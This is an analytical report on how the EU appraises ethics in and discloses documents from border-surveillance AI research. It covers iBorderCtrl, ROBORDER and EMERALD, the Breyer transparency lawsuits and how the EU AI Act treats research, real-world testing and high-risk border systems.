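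Outsiders usually cannot tell who reviewed a particular project. Article 19 requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures transparent, but this does not override the confidentiality of their content. REA withheld the names and affiliations of ROBORDER's reviewers. The applicant receives the findings in an Ethics Summary Report, which outsiders have to request. The public might not see later ethics deliverables because, like other deliverables, they have dissemination levels that can restrict access.

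Reviewers can read any proposal without a security clearance, but a later check or review may involve classified test results. In the hypothetical border-surveillance project, a reviewer without a clearance could read the applicant's promise to compare false alarms between groups, but not the CONFIDENTIEL table of results.

### The project's own ethics adviser

Many projects also have their own ethics adviser, or a board of at least three members. The consortium can propose one, or the reviewers can require it. The European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023) sets out the rules for both. An adviser required by the reviewers must be external to the project and independent of the consortium. The reviewers also set the main points of the mandate and how often the adviser reports to the funder. If the consortium proposed the adviser, independence is "highly advisable"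 but external status is optional.

In both cases, the consortium appoints the adviser. The fee presumably comes from the project's budget. The slides on screening describe an ethics mentor, a less formal alternative, as "not paid", which suggests that advisers are paid. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because an adviser who recommends cancelling a trial creates problems for the people who chose and pay her, and who may want an adviser for their next project. The Commission's guidance defines conflicts to include economic interests and financial constraints that may compromise independence. A strict reading of this definition could cover the fee itself.

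The guidance gives advisers some protection. They can recommend an ethics check or review to the funder "without any restriction", and they are not responsible for the consortium's compliance. They are expected to keep "the courage to be strict" but to avoid obstructing the work unnecessarily. They may not reveal anything about the project without written approval from the consortium or the funder, so an adviser who finds a serious problem can warn the funder but, without that approval, not the public. An adviser may also need a security clearance to find problems in classified material.

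The funder could remove most of the conflict by choosing the adviser from its own list of experts and paying the fee directly. Publishing the adviser's reports would also help. NAUTILOS, an ocean-monitoring project under Horizon 2020, put its ethics board's reports online (*EthAB Reports*, 2025). A border project would have to remove more before publication, but not everything.

### How many projects the appraisal changes or stops

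The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) has the best figures. Of 14,969 funded projects with a completed appraisal, 90.6% passed without conditions and 9.4%, or 1,406 projects, had conditions attached. Another 831 were still awaiting a result. Under Horizon 2020, 44% had passed without conditions.

The likely reason fewer projects have requirements, according to the Commission, is that screeners can no longer write them, a change it made to save applicants work. The decrease therefore does not show that research has become more ethical. The numbers cover all fields, including medicine and agriculture, and the evaluation does not report security research separately. They also include only funded projects, so they do not show how many proposals failed.

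It is also not known whether the lighter procedure identifies the right projects. According to the evaluation, the quality of the appraisals cannot be assessed because nobody monitors it. The Commission says it is not aware of any increase in relevant incidents. For security AI, this is weak evidence that the procedure works, since many results are restricted and a tool may do most of its harm after the project has ended. The Commission also has no estimate of the workload the procedure causes, so it cannot assess the benefits or drawbacks of having made it lighter.

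REA told Chiusi (2024) that one border security proposal, EMERALD, had failed on ethical grounds under Horizon 2020, and none had under Horizon Europe by the end of 2023. The EMERALD consortium had sought nearly €6 million to combine data from patrol boats, drones, underwater vehicles and satellites.

The European Commission's *Ethics Summary Report* (2020), which REA released with redactions, describes two rounds of questions that reviewers put to the applicants over several months. The reviewers found that the trials might involve refugees, including children, who could not give informed consent. They also found that the applicants had given too little detail on the risks from the drones, and noted that live exercises could endanger bystanders.

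EMERALD was instead rejected because the panel found that it lacked an exclusively civil focus, since one of its aims was to make Europe's defence industry more competitive. The applicants said they had chosen their words badly and offered to change the wording to "providers of security technologies", but the panel did not accept this. According to Chiusi, the rejection letter stated that the other ethical issues were not part of the grounds. Yet the formal decision from the European Commission (2020) gives the reason as "Failed ethics review". Someone who only counts such decisions would therefore wrongly conclude that the EU stopped EMERALD to protect refugees.

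A rigorous appraisal can still produce few refusals, because reviewers may fix bad proposals through conditions and applicants who expect a refusal may never apply. But ROBORDER received funding even though some of its possible outputs were intended for the "defence sector" and "military units", so the reviewers do not seem to have applied even the civil-only rule consistently.

### The criticism from RANGER and MARISA

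Some of the most useful criticism of the appraisal comes from people who did ethics work inside EU projects. Sari Sarlio-Siintola worked on the ethics of two maritime projects under Horizon 2020, RANGER and MARISA. RANGER combined new radar technologies to detect and track suspicious vessels (CORDIS). MARISA developed a toolkit that merges data from many sources, including openly available information from the internet (Rajamäki, Sarlio-Siintola and Simola, 2018, *Ethics of Open Source Intelligence Applied by Maritime Law Enforcement Authorities*).

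In a passage that Chiusi quotes, *An Ethical Framework for Maritime Surveillance Technology Projects* (Sarlio-Siintola, Tammilehto and Siintola, 2019) argues that the Horizon 2020 guidelines concentrate on traditional questions of research integrity and offer much less help with trials in real settings or with "the final product/solution itself". The traditional questions concern how researchers treat participants and data, and whether they report their work honestly.

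Maritime surveillance illustrates the difference. Researchers can get signed consent from a coastguard officer who tests a new radar, but not from the people in a migrant boat that appears on the screen. If the boat is in distress, someone has to decide whether the researchers must raise the alarm. Once the system is in regular use, the question is whether a coastguard uses it to rescue such boats or to turn them back. Chiusi quotes Siintola as warning that greater surveillance capacity brings greater duties to help people in distress.

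EMERALD's summary report supports the criticism. In the parts that REA did not redact, the reviewers consider consent, personal data, bystanders and theft of the technology by criminals, but not what a lawful user would do to asylum seekers found by the finished system.

RANGER's own ethics report went further than the funder's questions. In *Societally Acceptable and Ethically Sustainable Way of Performing Maritime Surveillance*, Sarlio-Siintola and Tammilehto (2019) examined the technology, its use and its business model as well as the research, and found the biggest challenges in border control. The MARISA team turned ethical issues into formal requirements, and a document quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *MARISA* describes the project as the first to do so systematically. This helps because engineers can test a requirement, such as alerting rescuers to a drifting boat, but can't test whether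 a system "respects human dignity".

Even a good method can end up serving the project more than the people it affects. In a 2019 article on EU security research, summarised by the European Parliamentary Research Service, Matthias Leese and colleagues see value in ethicists working inside projects but warn that political, commercial and security pressures can reduce this work to a stamp of approval.

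The Commission does not seem to have answered Sarlio-Siintola and her colleagues directly, but its later guidance is a partial reply. AI was not among the main fields of the Horizon 2020 appraisal, but it now has its own section, with questions about deployment and social harm. The 2023 guidance on advisers defines the purpose of ethics as protecting everyone the research affects, not only its participants. Fernandez-Ranada recommends testing for bias during development with counterfactual methods, which change one detail about a person, such as nationality, and check whether the result changes too.

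Chiusi sees more emphasis on external audits under Horizon Europe but thinks the underlying logic is unchanged. That seems a little harsh about the ethics questions, which now clearly cover the finished system, but fairer about the procedure. Applicants answer the questions before the system exists, most projects then receive no specific conditions, and the checks end when the project does. Live trials are easier to oversee because they take place during the grant. The funder could require an ethics review before each trial, using the laboratory results.

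### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund also relies on an ethics self-assessment, and its applicants use the same European Commission guide. But its research has the opposite purpose. The fund's regulation, as Eurlexa reproduces it, defines a research action as one with "an exclusive focus on defence applications". The guide adapts the questions to that focus.

| Question about the AI system | Horizon Europe | European Defence Fund |
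|---|---|---|
| Could it discriminate against people? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it replace or influence human decisions? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it harm society, for example through mass surveillance? | Yes | No |
| Is it part of a weapon system? | No | Yes |

Applicants proposing an AI weapon must state which functions are automated and whether these could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the weapon can defend itself autonomously, they must also state whether it reliably distinguishes threats from everything else. They must justify the need for these functions and explain how humans keep meaningful control. The fund cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave humans no meaningful control over whom to strike.

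These questions are more concrete than most of those for civil projects, and a reviewer can compare the answers with a design. Leaving out a question about mass surveillance is harder to justify, because an army's drone swarm can watch a city as well as a battlefield, and the people it watches have the same interest in privacy whichever fund paid for it.

The division also works poorly for the EIC Accelerator, which has newly opened to dual-use companies. Under the 2021 guide, a start-up that sells drones to both farmers and armies would have to answer the Horizon Europe question about mass surveillance but none of the questions about weapons. Unless the Commission has adapted the form for such applicants, reviewers would have to notice the military risks themselves or rely on the company to mention them under "other ethics issues".

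## What the public can obtain: the iBorderCtrl and ROBORDER requests

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents, lets anyone request a deliverable that a consortium has kept confidential. In 2018 the German civil-liberties activist Patrick Breyer requested documents on iBorderCtrl, a project that developed a lie detector for borders, and he later sued REA, the EU's research agency. AlgorithmWatch requested documents on ROBORDER, a project on swarms of patrol robots. Both received some material, but little of what would show how the systems affect people.

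### How a request works

Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, may request a document without giving a reason. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the first of two judgments in Breyer's case, explains these rules in detail. The right covers every document an agency holds, including those it receives from others, so it applies to a consortium's deliverables as well as to REA's own letters. Travellers who are neither EU citizens nor EU residents have no such right, although border technology is mostly aimed at them.

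If the agency refuses all or part of a request, the applicant can send a "confirmatory application" asking it to reconsider. After a second refusal, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman. Within the Commission, a central unit handles confirmatory applications so that the department that refused does not review its own decision, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)239* (2025). REA is a separate agency, and it made both decisions in Breyer's case.

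An agency that wants to refuse a request must first check whether the document falls under one of the exceptions in Article 4 of the regulation. It must then establish that disclosure would specifically and actually harm the interest that the exception protects. Finally, it must check whether blacking out some passages would prevent the harm and, if so, release the rest.

### Which grounds can give way

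Article 4 treats the three grounds that REA usually cites differently.

| Ground for refusal | Must the agency consider releasing part of the document? | Can an overriding public interest prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | Yes | No |
| Privacy and integrity of the individual | Yes | No |
| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a test report shows that a border system wrongly flags one nationality five times as often as the others. If REA withholds the report to protect a company's methods, an applicant can argue that the public's interest in discovering discrimination outweighs the company's interest. That argument has no legal weight if REA withholds the report because knowing the alarm threshold would help smugglers. The applicant can then argue only that disclosure would not endanger security, or that REA could black out the threshold and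 release the error rates.

An agency that could plausibly cite either security or commercial interests therefore has a reason to choose security. In the iBorderCtrl case, REA cited commercial interests, so Breyer could at least ask the judges to weigh the public interest.

### The iBorderCtrl project

The EU gave iBorderCtrl €4.5 million for three years of work starting in September 2016. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, travellers would answer standard questions in front of a webcam at home, and software would judge from their faces and behaviour whether they were lying. AI Regulation's *EU iBorderCtrl* adds that the questions covered topics such as the reason for the trip and the contents of the luggage. The system then produced a score, and a border guard would more closely examine anyone flagged as a possible danger. The consortium tested the system in 2018 in countries including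 Hungary and Greece.

The "Automatic Deception Detection System" was one of seven components. Others checked documents, matched faces, searched for hidden people and assessed risk.

The scientific basis for the lie detector was weak. According to Patrick Breyer, the only published assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a consortium member whose researchers had patented the technology and were selling it through a company called Silent Talker. Independent scientists doubt that very brief facial movements, known as "micro-expressions", can show whether a statement is true. The developers said they did not know which signs the software treated as deception, because it had learned them from data. It could have been reacting to tiredness or nerves, which are common at borders.

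The Commission defended the project in 2019 by saying that independent experts had confirmed its scientific assumptions, including the detector's "statistical significance". Statistical significance means only that chance is unlikely to explain a result. A detector that is right about 55 people in 100 can reach it if enough people take part in the test. A border authority needs to know the detector's separate error rates for truthful travellers and liars.

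In reply to Breyer's parliamentary questions, the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated what share of people the system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. Even with complete disclosure, the public might therefore not have learned how well the detector worked at a border. According to Breyer, REA also explained in court that a project can get EU funding without using scientifically recognised methods.

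### What REA refused

On 5 November 2018 Breyer asked REA for documents on the project's authorisation and documents the consortium had produced during the project. In its first reply, REA ignored the authorisation documents and refused access to most of the others, citing privacy and commercial interests. Breyer asked REA to reconsider and agreed that it could black out people's names, which largely removed the privacy problem.

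In its second decision, in January 2019, REA considered 15 deliverables. It refused access to 11, released parts of three, and noted that one was already public. The refused documents included the ethics adviser's first report and a report on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people.

REA gave the consortium members' commercial interests as the reason. It argued that competitors could learn the consortium's strategies and weaknesses or copy its methods, and that disclosure could make it harder for the members to attract investors and could damage their reputations. REA said these arguments applied to the ethics reports because those reports analysed the project's own tools and methods.

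REA also relied on the label "confidential", which the grant agreement gave to nearly all the requested documents. It argued that researchers might avoid EU projects if outsiders could obtain such material. The EU General Court held that the label suggests a document may be sensitive but is not sufficient grounds for refusal, so the agency still has to examine the contents. This limit matters because otherwise applicants for public money could decide in advance what the public may read.

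EU courts sometimes let an agency presume that disclosing a certain category of document would be harmful, without examining each one. REA wanted such a presumption for confidential research documents, but the court did not rule on this because REA had examined the documents individually. REA or another agency could therefore still try to rely on a presumption in a later case.

### What the judges found in the documents

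In November 2020 the court ordered REA to hand over the grant agreement and the confidential versions of the disputed documents. The judges read them, but Breyer had to argue his case without seeing them. Under the court's rules of procedure, an applicant does not receive such material, since otherwise anyone could get a secret document by suing for it.

The judges found that REA had described some of the documents incorrectly. REA had refused access to document D1.3, saying it contained ethical and legal evaluations of the project's technology, but it actually contained the ethics adviser's CV and a letter accepting the job. During the case, REA gave a new reason, that disclosure could harm the adviser's independence and commercial interests. The court rejected this because REA's decision had mentioned only the consortium members' interests, and the adviser was independent of them.

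REA said its redactions in another document, on devices for collecting data, covered the techniques that the project used. The judges found that the redactions also covered objective descriptions of products already on the market, some taken from public sources.

Breyer could hardly have proved either mistake. The method is useful for checking an agency's claims about a document, but judges are not experts in machine learning. They could distinguish a CV from an ethics evaluation but did not have to judge the evaluations' quality.

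The court gave its judgment on 15 December 2021, in case T-158/19. The table groups the 15 deliverables by subject.

| Deliverables | REA in January 2019 | The court in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report, report on profiling and stigmatisation, legal and ethical review | Refused | Annulled the refusal of the general parts |
| Ethics adviser's CV and acceptance letter | Refused | Annulled the refusal |
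| Requirements analysis and system architecture | Refused | Annulled the refusal of the general parts |
| Data collection devices | Released in part | Found that REA had withheld too much |
| Two communication plans | Released in part | Found that REA had withheld too much |
| Yearly communication report | Already public | Not in dispute |
| Quality management plan and four progress reports | Refused | Upheld the refusal |

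The court annulled parts of REA's decision and left REA to decide again, based on the court's reasons, which passages to release. It also annulled the decision to the extent that REA had failed to deal with the request for the authorisation documents.

The court separated the general discussion in the ethics reports from the material specific to iBorderCtrl. The general parts described EU border policy, the law on data protection and fundamental rights, and the problems that any automated lie detector or risk assessment would raise. They drew on public sources and revealed none of the consortium's know-how, so commercial interests could not justify withholding them. The specific parts described how the project dealt with profiling, false positives and negatives, and the risk of stigmatising people. The court accepted that these parts could reveal the consortium's methods to competitors.

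This makes sense if the only question is what a competitor could use. Public scrutiny requires nearly the opposite, because readers can find the general law in a library but can learn about this system's errors only from the documents about it. The court did reject REA's argument about reputation, holding that the fact that a system like iBorderCtrl raises ethical and legal concerns is not a trade secret.

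The quality plan and the progress reports remained entirely confidential because the court found that they revealed how the consortium organised its work and designed the system. According to Patrick Breyer, the progress reports also cover risks that arose during the project and the measures taken against them.

### The communication plan

In March 2021, before the judgment, Breyer told the court that he had removed the black bars from one of the documents, a communication plan, and he put the full text on his website. The plan acknowledged that using the technology at borders would require "a statutory legal basis". To encourage such a change in the law, the consortium intended to present its work to members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

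Patrick Breyer calls this lobbying at the EU's expense. Projects are expected to tell policymakers about their results, so the contacts alone are not surprising. But the Commission had publicly described iBorderCtrl as research that did not involve deploying a working system. A plan to promote the laws needed for deployment is difficult to reconcile with that description. It is also hard to see what a competitor would gain from reading the plan.

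The court found that REA had withheld too much of this plan and its later version. Plans to approach potential business partners deserved protection, but REA had not explained why most of the other hidden promotional activities were more sensitive than those it had released. But the judges also criticised Breyer for bypassing the legal procedure. He had to pay the costs relating to the uncensored text, while REA paid half of his other costs and most of its own.

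### Why the public interest did not prevail

The court had to decide whether an overriding public interest justified disclosing the passages that did contain commercial information. Breyer argued that the public had paid for the research, that scientists and journalists needed to examine it, and that the project raised serious questions about fundamental rights. He also argued that democratic debate was needed before any change in the law, and that money would be wasted if the technology could not legally be used.

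The applicant must prove that such an interest exists. According to the EU General Court, this means identifying concrete circumstances that make transparency particularly important in the case at hand, and general considerations are not enough. This is difficult for someone who has not read the documents, because the best evidence for disclosure may be in the part the agency has blacked out.

The judges thought that the funding programme's rules already served the public interest. Consortium members had to disseminate their results, for example through scientific publications, and supply summaries for REA to publish. EU institutions and member states could request further information. Participants also had to respect fundamental rights, and the Commission had to monitor whether they did. Finally, the judges reasoned that iBorderCtrl only tested technology, so Breyer's concerns were about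 its possible future use.

The court agreed that the public has an interest in debating whether this kind of surveillance technology is desirable and whether it should receive public money. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this finding in its statement *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. But the court thought people could hold that debate using the published results.

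This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The duty to disseminate results has exceptions for intellectual property, security and other legitimate interests, so a consortium can leave out of its publications much of the information that REA withholds from an applicant. The results also appear only after the EU has spent the money. According to Patrick Breyer, REA's lawyer took a harder line at the hearing and said that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary".

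In his press release on the judgment, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer called it an important partial success and predicted that trade secrets would "no longer be a killer argument". He also wanted the law changed so that the public would not have to wait years for information about a specific project.

### The appeal

Breyer appealed in February 2022. He no longer disputed that the remaining passages contained protected commercial information, and argued only that the public interest outweighed that protection. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 in case C-135/22 P, but it found two errors in the General Court's reasoning. The law firm De Bandt explains both in its analysis of the judgment, *Breyer Case*.

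The General Court was wrong to treat access by EU institutions and member states as a way of satisfying the public's interest. Those bodies receive information for making policy and must keep it confidential, whereas Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to the public. When a ministry reads a confidential report, a journalist who wants to check that ministry still cannot see it.

The second error concerned fundamental rights. The General Court had answered Breyer's concerns partly by noting that the participants had to respect those rights. The Court of Justice held that this obligation does not create a presumption of compliance. It also cannot justify refusing access to documents that people want to use to check whether the participants and the EU institutions have complied. The same reasoning applies to the commitments that consortia make during the ethics appraisal, which are not evidence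 of what the consortia later did.

These errors did not change the result, because the General Court had made both points only for completeness and its other reasons were enough to support the decision. The Court of Justice agreed that public funding can create a genuine interest in access, but held that this general ground cannot by itself outweigh commercial interests. It also upheld the view that Breyer's concerns were really about a "possible future deployment under real conditions", as AI Regulation quotes the judgment, and that disseminating the results would address them.

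ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, objected to this reasoning in *EU*. It saw no justification for delaying public debate until a technology is deployed, and wanted taxpayers to be able to examine such projects from the start. De Bandt was more hopeful and described the judgment as a first step by courts that had repeatedly been reluctant to recognise an overriding public interest.

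In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer says the court established that a funder may keep secret only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, that results are not automatically trade secrets, and that the public can request documents while a project is still running. ARTICLE 19 lists the same principles in almost the same words. These principles are useful to future applicants, but the first gives them less access than it seems to, because in the iBorderCtrl case information about tools and technologies included the analysis of false positives and the measures against stigmatisation.

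An overriding public interest can outweigh commercial interests. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release technical standards that formed part of EU law, accepting that people must be able to know the law that applies to them. The Commission lists this judgment among those that clarify the concept of overriding public interest. A research report is not part of the law, so an applicant like Breyer would need a different argument. Evidence that a system was already in use, or that a trial had harmed someone, would probably be a better basis than the project's public funding. The General Court had noted that Breyer did not claim any violation of test participants' rights.

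### What REA later released

After the first judgment, REA gave Patrick Breyer a large number of documents with considerable redactions, and he published them in September 2023. He obtained no more through the appeal. Breyer, a party to the case and a long-standing opponent of the technology, says the released parts prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. But a legal review is supposed to list the obstacles to using a system, so listing them does not prove that the consortium had decided to ignore them. The obstacles do show that the public had a good reason to want the review.

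The passages on iBorderCtrl's specific risks remain confidential, including those on false positives and negatives, the risk of stigmatising groups, and the safeguards for its operation. The details of the system's components and the assessments of the quality of its results also remain confidential. Breyer's request took almost five years from the first letter to the final judgment, which came four years after the project's planned end.

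It may now be worth requesting the documents again. The grant agreement required the parties to keep documents confidential during the project and for four years after its planned 36 months. By the dates in the EU General Court's judgment, this period ended around the end of August 2023, a week before the Court of Justice ruled. Anyone may make a new request for documents that an agency has already refused, and the agency must then consider whether a change in the law or the facts affects its earlier reasons. REA could still cite the companies' trade secrets, which may still be worth protecting, but its argument would be weaker than in 2019 because the contractual duty of confidentiality has lapsed and the technology is several years older.

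### The ROBORDER requests

AlgorithmWatch's requests about ROBORDER came after the project had ended, so REA could not argue that disclosure would disturb work in progress. Chiusi wanted to know how the consortium had evaluated its patrol robots' performance. REA at first refused to disclose the evaluation method, citing public security and commercial interests, the latter because competitors could, it argued, benefit from the information.

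REA eventually provided information on the method. This suggests its first refusal was too broad, although REA may have found a way to describe the evaluation without the sensitive parts. Chiusi obtained the information only by persisting, and someone with less time might have accepted the first answer.

But REA refused to give him any part of deliverable D1.1, a draft that described how ROBORDER would operate, what it would be used for and what requirements it had to meet, including technical, ethical and legal ones. REA argued that disclosing the contents, such as the operational aspects of the surveillance system and its individual components, would undermine public security.

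Some of this is plausible, since a smuggler could learn from an operating concept where the robots patrol and which sensors they carry. The argument is much weaker for the ethical and legal requirements. For instance, a smuggler would learn very little from a rule that the system must delete images of bystanders after a certain time. The duty to consider partial access applies to security as well as commercial interests, so REA should have looked for passages it could safely release.

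REA also withheld the iBorderCtrl requirements analysis in full, but the judges found that much of it described ordinary border procedures and existing technology. Security was not at issue there, so the ruling does not decide the ROBORDER case, but it shows that an independent reader can find ordinary material in a document withheld in full. Without a lawsuit or an Ombudsman inquiry, outsiders must rely on REA's description of D1.1, even though REA had described an adviser's CV as an ethical evaluation.

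### Public security in court

Sea-Watch's case against Frontex, the EU's border agency, shows how hard it is to challenge a refusal based on security. Sea-Watch, a German organisation that rescues people in the central Mediterranean, asked Frontex for documents about an aerial operation in July 2021. It wanted to check that Frontex and national authorities had not taken part in pushbacks (unlawfully turning back migrants trying to enter the EU). Frontex refused access to 73 documents, including reports, minutes, photographs and videos, according to *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access* (Bion, 2024).

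Frontex relied on several exceptions, public security in particular. It also refused to release redacted versions, because the work of redacting them would be disproportionate to the little that remained. On 24 April 2024, in case T-205/22, the General Court rejected most of Sea-Watch's arguments. It annulled only the refusal to release the photographs and videos, because Frontex had not mentioned that the photographs existed and so had given no reason for withholding them.

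The case did not concern AI research, but a request for a security-sensitive deliverable would face the same rules. Sea-Watch wanted to know whether public authorities had broken the law. That is about as strong a public interest as an applicant can have, but it could not outweigh the risk Frontex described under the security exception. Sea-Watch won because of a procedural failure, and Frontex could in principle refuse the photographs again if it explained the refusal properly.

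Breyer similarly had his clearest successes where REA had ignored part of his request or had given a reason that did not match the document. Applicants may therefore do better to look for gaps and inconsistencies in a refusal than to rely mainly on the importance of the subject. The duty to give reasons still helps the public, because an agency that has to list and describe each document reveals at least that the document exists.

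### The Ombudsman and the wider figures

A complaint to the European Ombudsman is a simpler alternative to a lawsuit. The Ombudsman's staff can inspect the withheld document, as the judges did in Breyer's case, but the Ombudsman cannot force an agency to release it. A complaint is also usually quicker. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2024) concerned a table summarising EU case law on access to documents. The Ombudsman found no reason for further inquiries and closed the case six months after the complaint, whereas Breyer waited two years and nine months for his first judgment.

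Few applicants contest a refusal. In 2024 the European Commission received 6,938 initial requests and 641 requests to reconsider, about one for every eleven. The Ombudsman opened 115 inquiries involving access to Commission documents that year and closed 111. The Ombudsman found maladministration, its term for a failure to act properly, in ten of the closed cases. Five of these concerned the refusal itself, three delay, and two the Commission's handling of the request. The year before, the Ombudsman had found maladministration in 13 of 78 closed cases, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)266* (2024).

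These numbers do not show that the other refusals were correct. Many people probably give up after the first refusal, and an institution may release a document during an inquiry without being found at fault. The figures also cover the Commission's own departments and not REA, so they are weak evidence about research deliverables. The home affairs and research departments each received less than 5% of the Commission's initial requests.

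Even fewer cases reach the courts. In 2024, applicants and others brought 23 new cases involving access to Commission documents. In its judgments that year, the General Court dismissed five challenges and partly annulled the Commission's decision in five others. Those who can afford to sue therefore have a reasonable chance of winning something, but a partial annulment may yield only a few more pages. A further appeal is possible only on points of law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* notes.

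Two rulings from 2025 added to this mixed record by favouring applicants, though neither concerned research. In July the General Court annulled the European Parliament's refusal to give its former vice-president Eva Kaili access to certain documents (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1031/23*, 2025). The judges rejected the Parliament's argument that disclosure would harm court proceedings.

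The other ruling, in case T-36/23, may matter more for border research. The New York Times and one of its journalists had challenged the Commission's claim that it did not have the documents they wanted. *Inconsistent and Imprecise Explanations*, an article on the case, counts it among those in which the EU courts have defended wider access. In 2024 the Commission replied in 568 cases that it held no matching documents. Chiusi reports in *The EU Spends Big on Border Tech* that REA gave him the same reply when he asked how border projects had used their results. But a report for the Commission's home affairs department had cited internal documentation on that subject, so an applicant could ask the department for those documents by name and challenge the reply if the department also said it had none.

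## What the EU AI Act covers and what it leaves out

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products. Most of its duties fall on a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, or on a deployer, which uses it. A research project may have neither, so a consortium can make many of its technical decisions before those duties begin.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk policing, migration and border systems to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have started. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the AI Act, marks each change.

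### From the laboratory to the border

The hypothetical border-surveillance software described earlier detects moving people and ranks the alarms for guards. The Act would treat it differently at each stage.

| Stage | Does the AI Act apply? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The university trains the model on recorded images | No | Article 2(8) |
| The consortium tests it on a training ground, with staff posing as migrants | Probably not | Articles 2(8) and 3(57) |
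| The consortium tests it on a real stretch of border | Yes, the rules on real-world testing | Articles 60 and 61 |
| The company supplies it to the border authority | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 | Articles 6, 8–17 and 43 |
| The authority uses it to direct patrols | The same | Articles 26, 27 and 49 |
| An army uses a version exclusively for defence | No | Article 2(3) |

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes any research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. Other EU law still applies, so the university must follow data protection law when it trains the detector on footage of real people, but it does not have to follow the Act's rules on the quality of training data.

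Article 2(6) separately excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion could cover a model that a university runs only to study how crowds move, but it would not cover the border software, which the consortium is developing for guards. If the border authority kept using the software to direct patrols for years, it also could not claim the exclusion by calling that use research.

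The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". A staged exercise on a training ground is probably a simulated environment, so it falls outside the Act. This is reasonable for the participants, who know what they are taking part in, but an authority may still decide to buy the system based on the results.

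### Trials on real people

Before a trial on a real border, the company must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Where national law provides for tacit approval, the company may treat the plan as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*. Elsewhere it must wait for authorisation. The trial may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six. Any ethical review that EU or national law requires continues separately.

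In countries with tacit approval, the authority has to act quickly to stop a trial. That may be difficult at first because national authorities have been set up late, a delay the European Union gives as one reason for the omnibus.

Participants must give informed consent before the test (Future of Life Institute, *Article 61*). Article 60(4)(i) makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would prevent the test (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60*), but then the test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the participants, and the testers must delete their personal data afterwards.

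It is unclear whether someone who crosses a field at night and appears on the screen is a subject under these rules, but the better reading is that they are, even if they don't know about the test. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, which could mean only the guards and volunteers. But the exception for law enforcement would then have little purpose, because guards and volunteers can easily be asked for consent.

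It is also unclear whether a border trial can use the exception. Article 3(46) defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security, and the Act lists border control separately elsewhere. A government that treats irregular entry as a crime could argue that the exception applies. Even then, guards could hardly use the alarms to intercept anyone, since interception is a negative effect for that person. The consortium would have to record the alarms and compare them later with what the patrols found. If the exception does not apply, the consortium would need consent from everyone the system detects, which in practice means using volunteers.

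### Defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that anyone, including a private company, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives part of the reason: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law governs defence.

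The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a company sells the same software to an army and a border authority, the Act covers only the border authority's use. A system is therefore not exempt merely because it has both civilian and military uses. Under the recital, if the police later borrow a military system, they are responsible for ensuring that it complies with the Act.

National security is a harder category to apply than defence. An intelligence service and a border authority may view the same surveillance data, and in a crisis a government may describe all border surveillance as national security. The Act does not define the term, and it has no special procedure for checking such a claim before a system goes into use.

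### Which border systems are high-risk

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 6 covers law enforcement, including profiling people during criminal investigations. Point 7 covers four uses in migration, asylum and border control: using polygraphs and similar tools, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications, and detecting or identifying people. The hypothetical software falls under the last use because its alarms send patrols towards people.

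Under the EU AI Act, a lie detector at the border is high-risk but not automatically illegal. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes the example of a system that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator", which is close to what iBorderCtrl developed. The Act's annex, as reproduced on Springlex, covers such tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law, so it does not itself authorise them.

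Classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do, as stated in its instructions, sales material and documentation (Article 3(12)). In the European Commission's example of maritime surveillance, software that detects people at sea is high-risk if it helps border guards intercept them, but not if it only helps rescuers find them. Similarly, a system can flag vehicles with unusually long journeys for technical inspection without being high-risk, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. It is high-risk if it flags a named traveller because of the same journey.

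A company could exploit this by describing a system for screening people as one for screening vehicles. The Commission has closed one such gap. If a system that produces only group statistics feeds a simple set of rules that flags individual travellers, the combination is high-risk, even though neither part would be high-risk alone.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work. For example, a tool that extracts all the location data from a phone without prioritising any of it could qualify, but one that uses phone data to check an asylum seeker's account of a journey could not.

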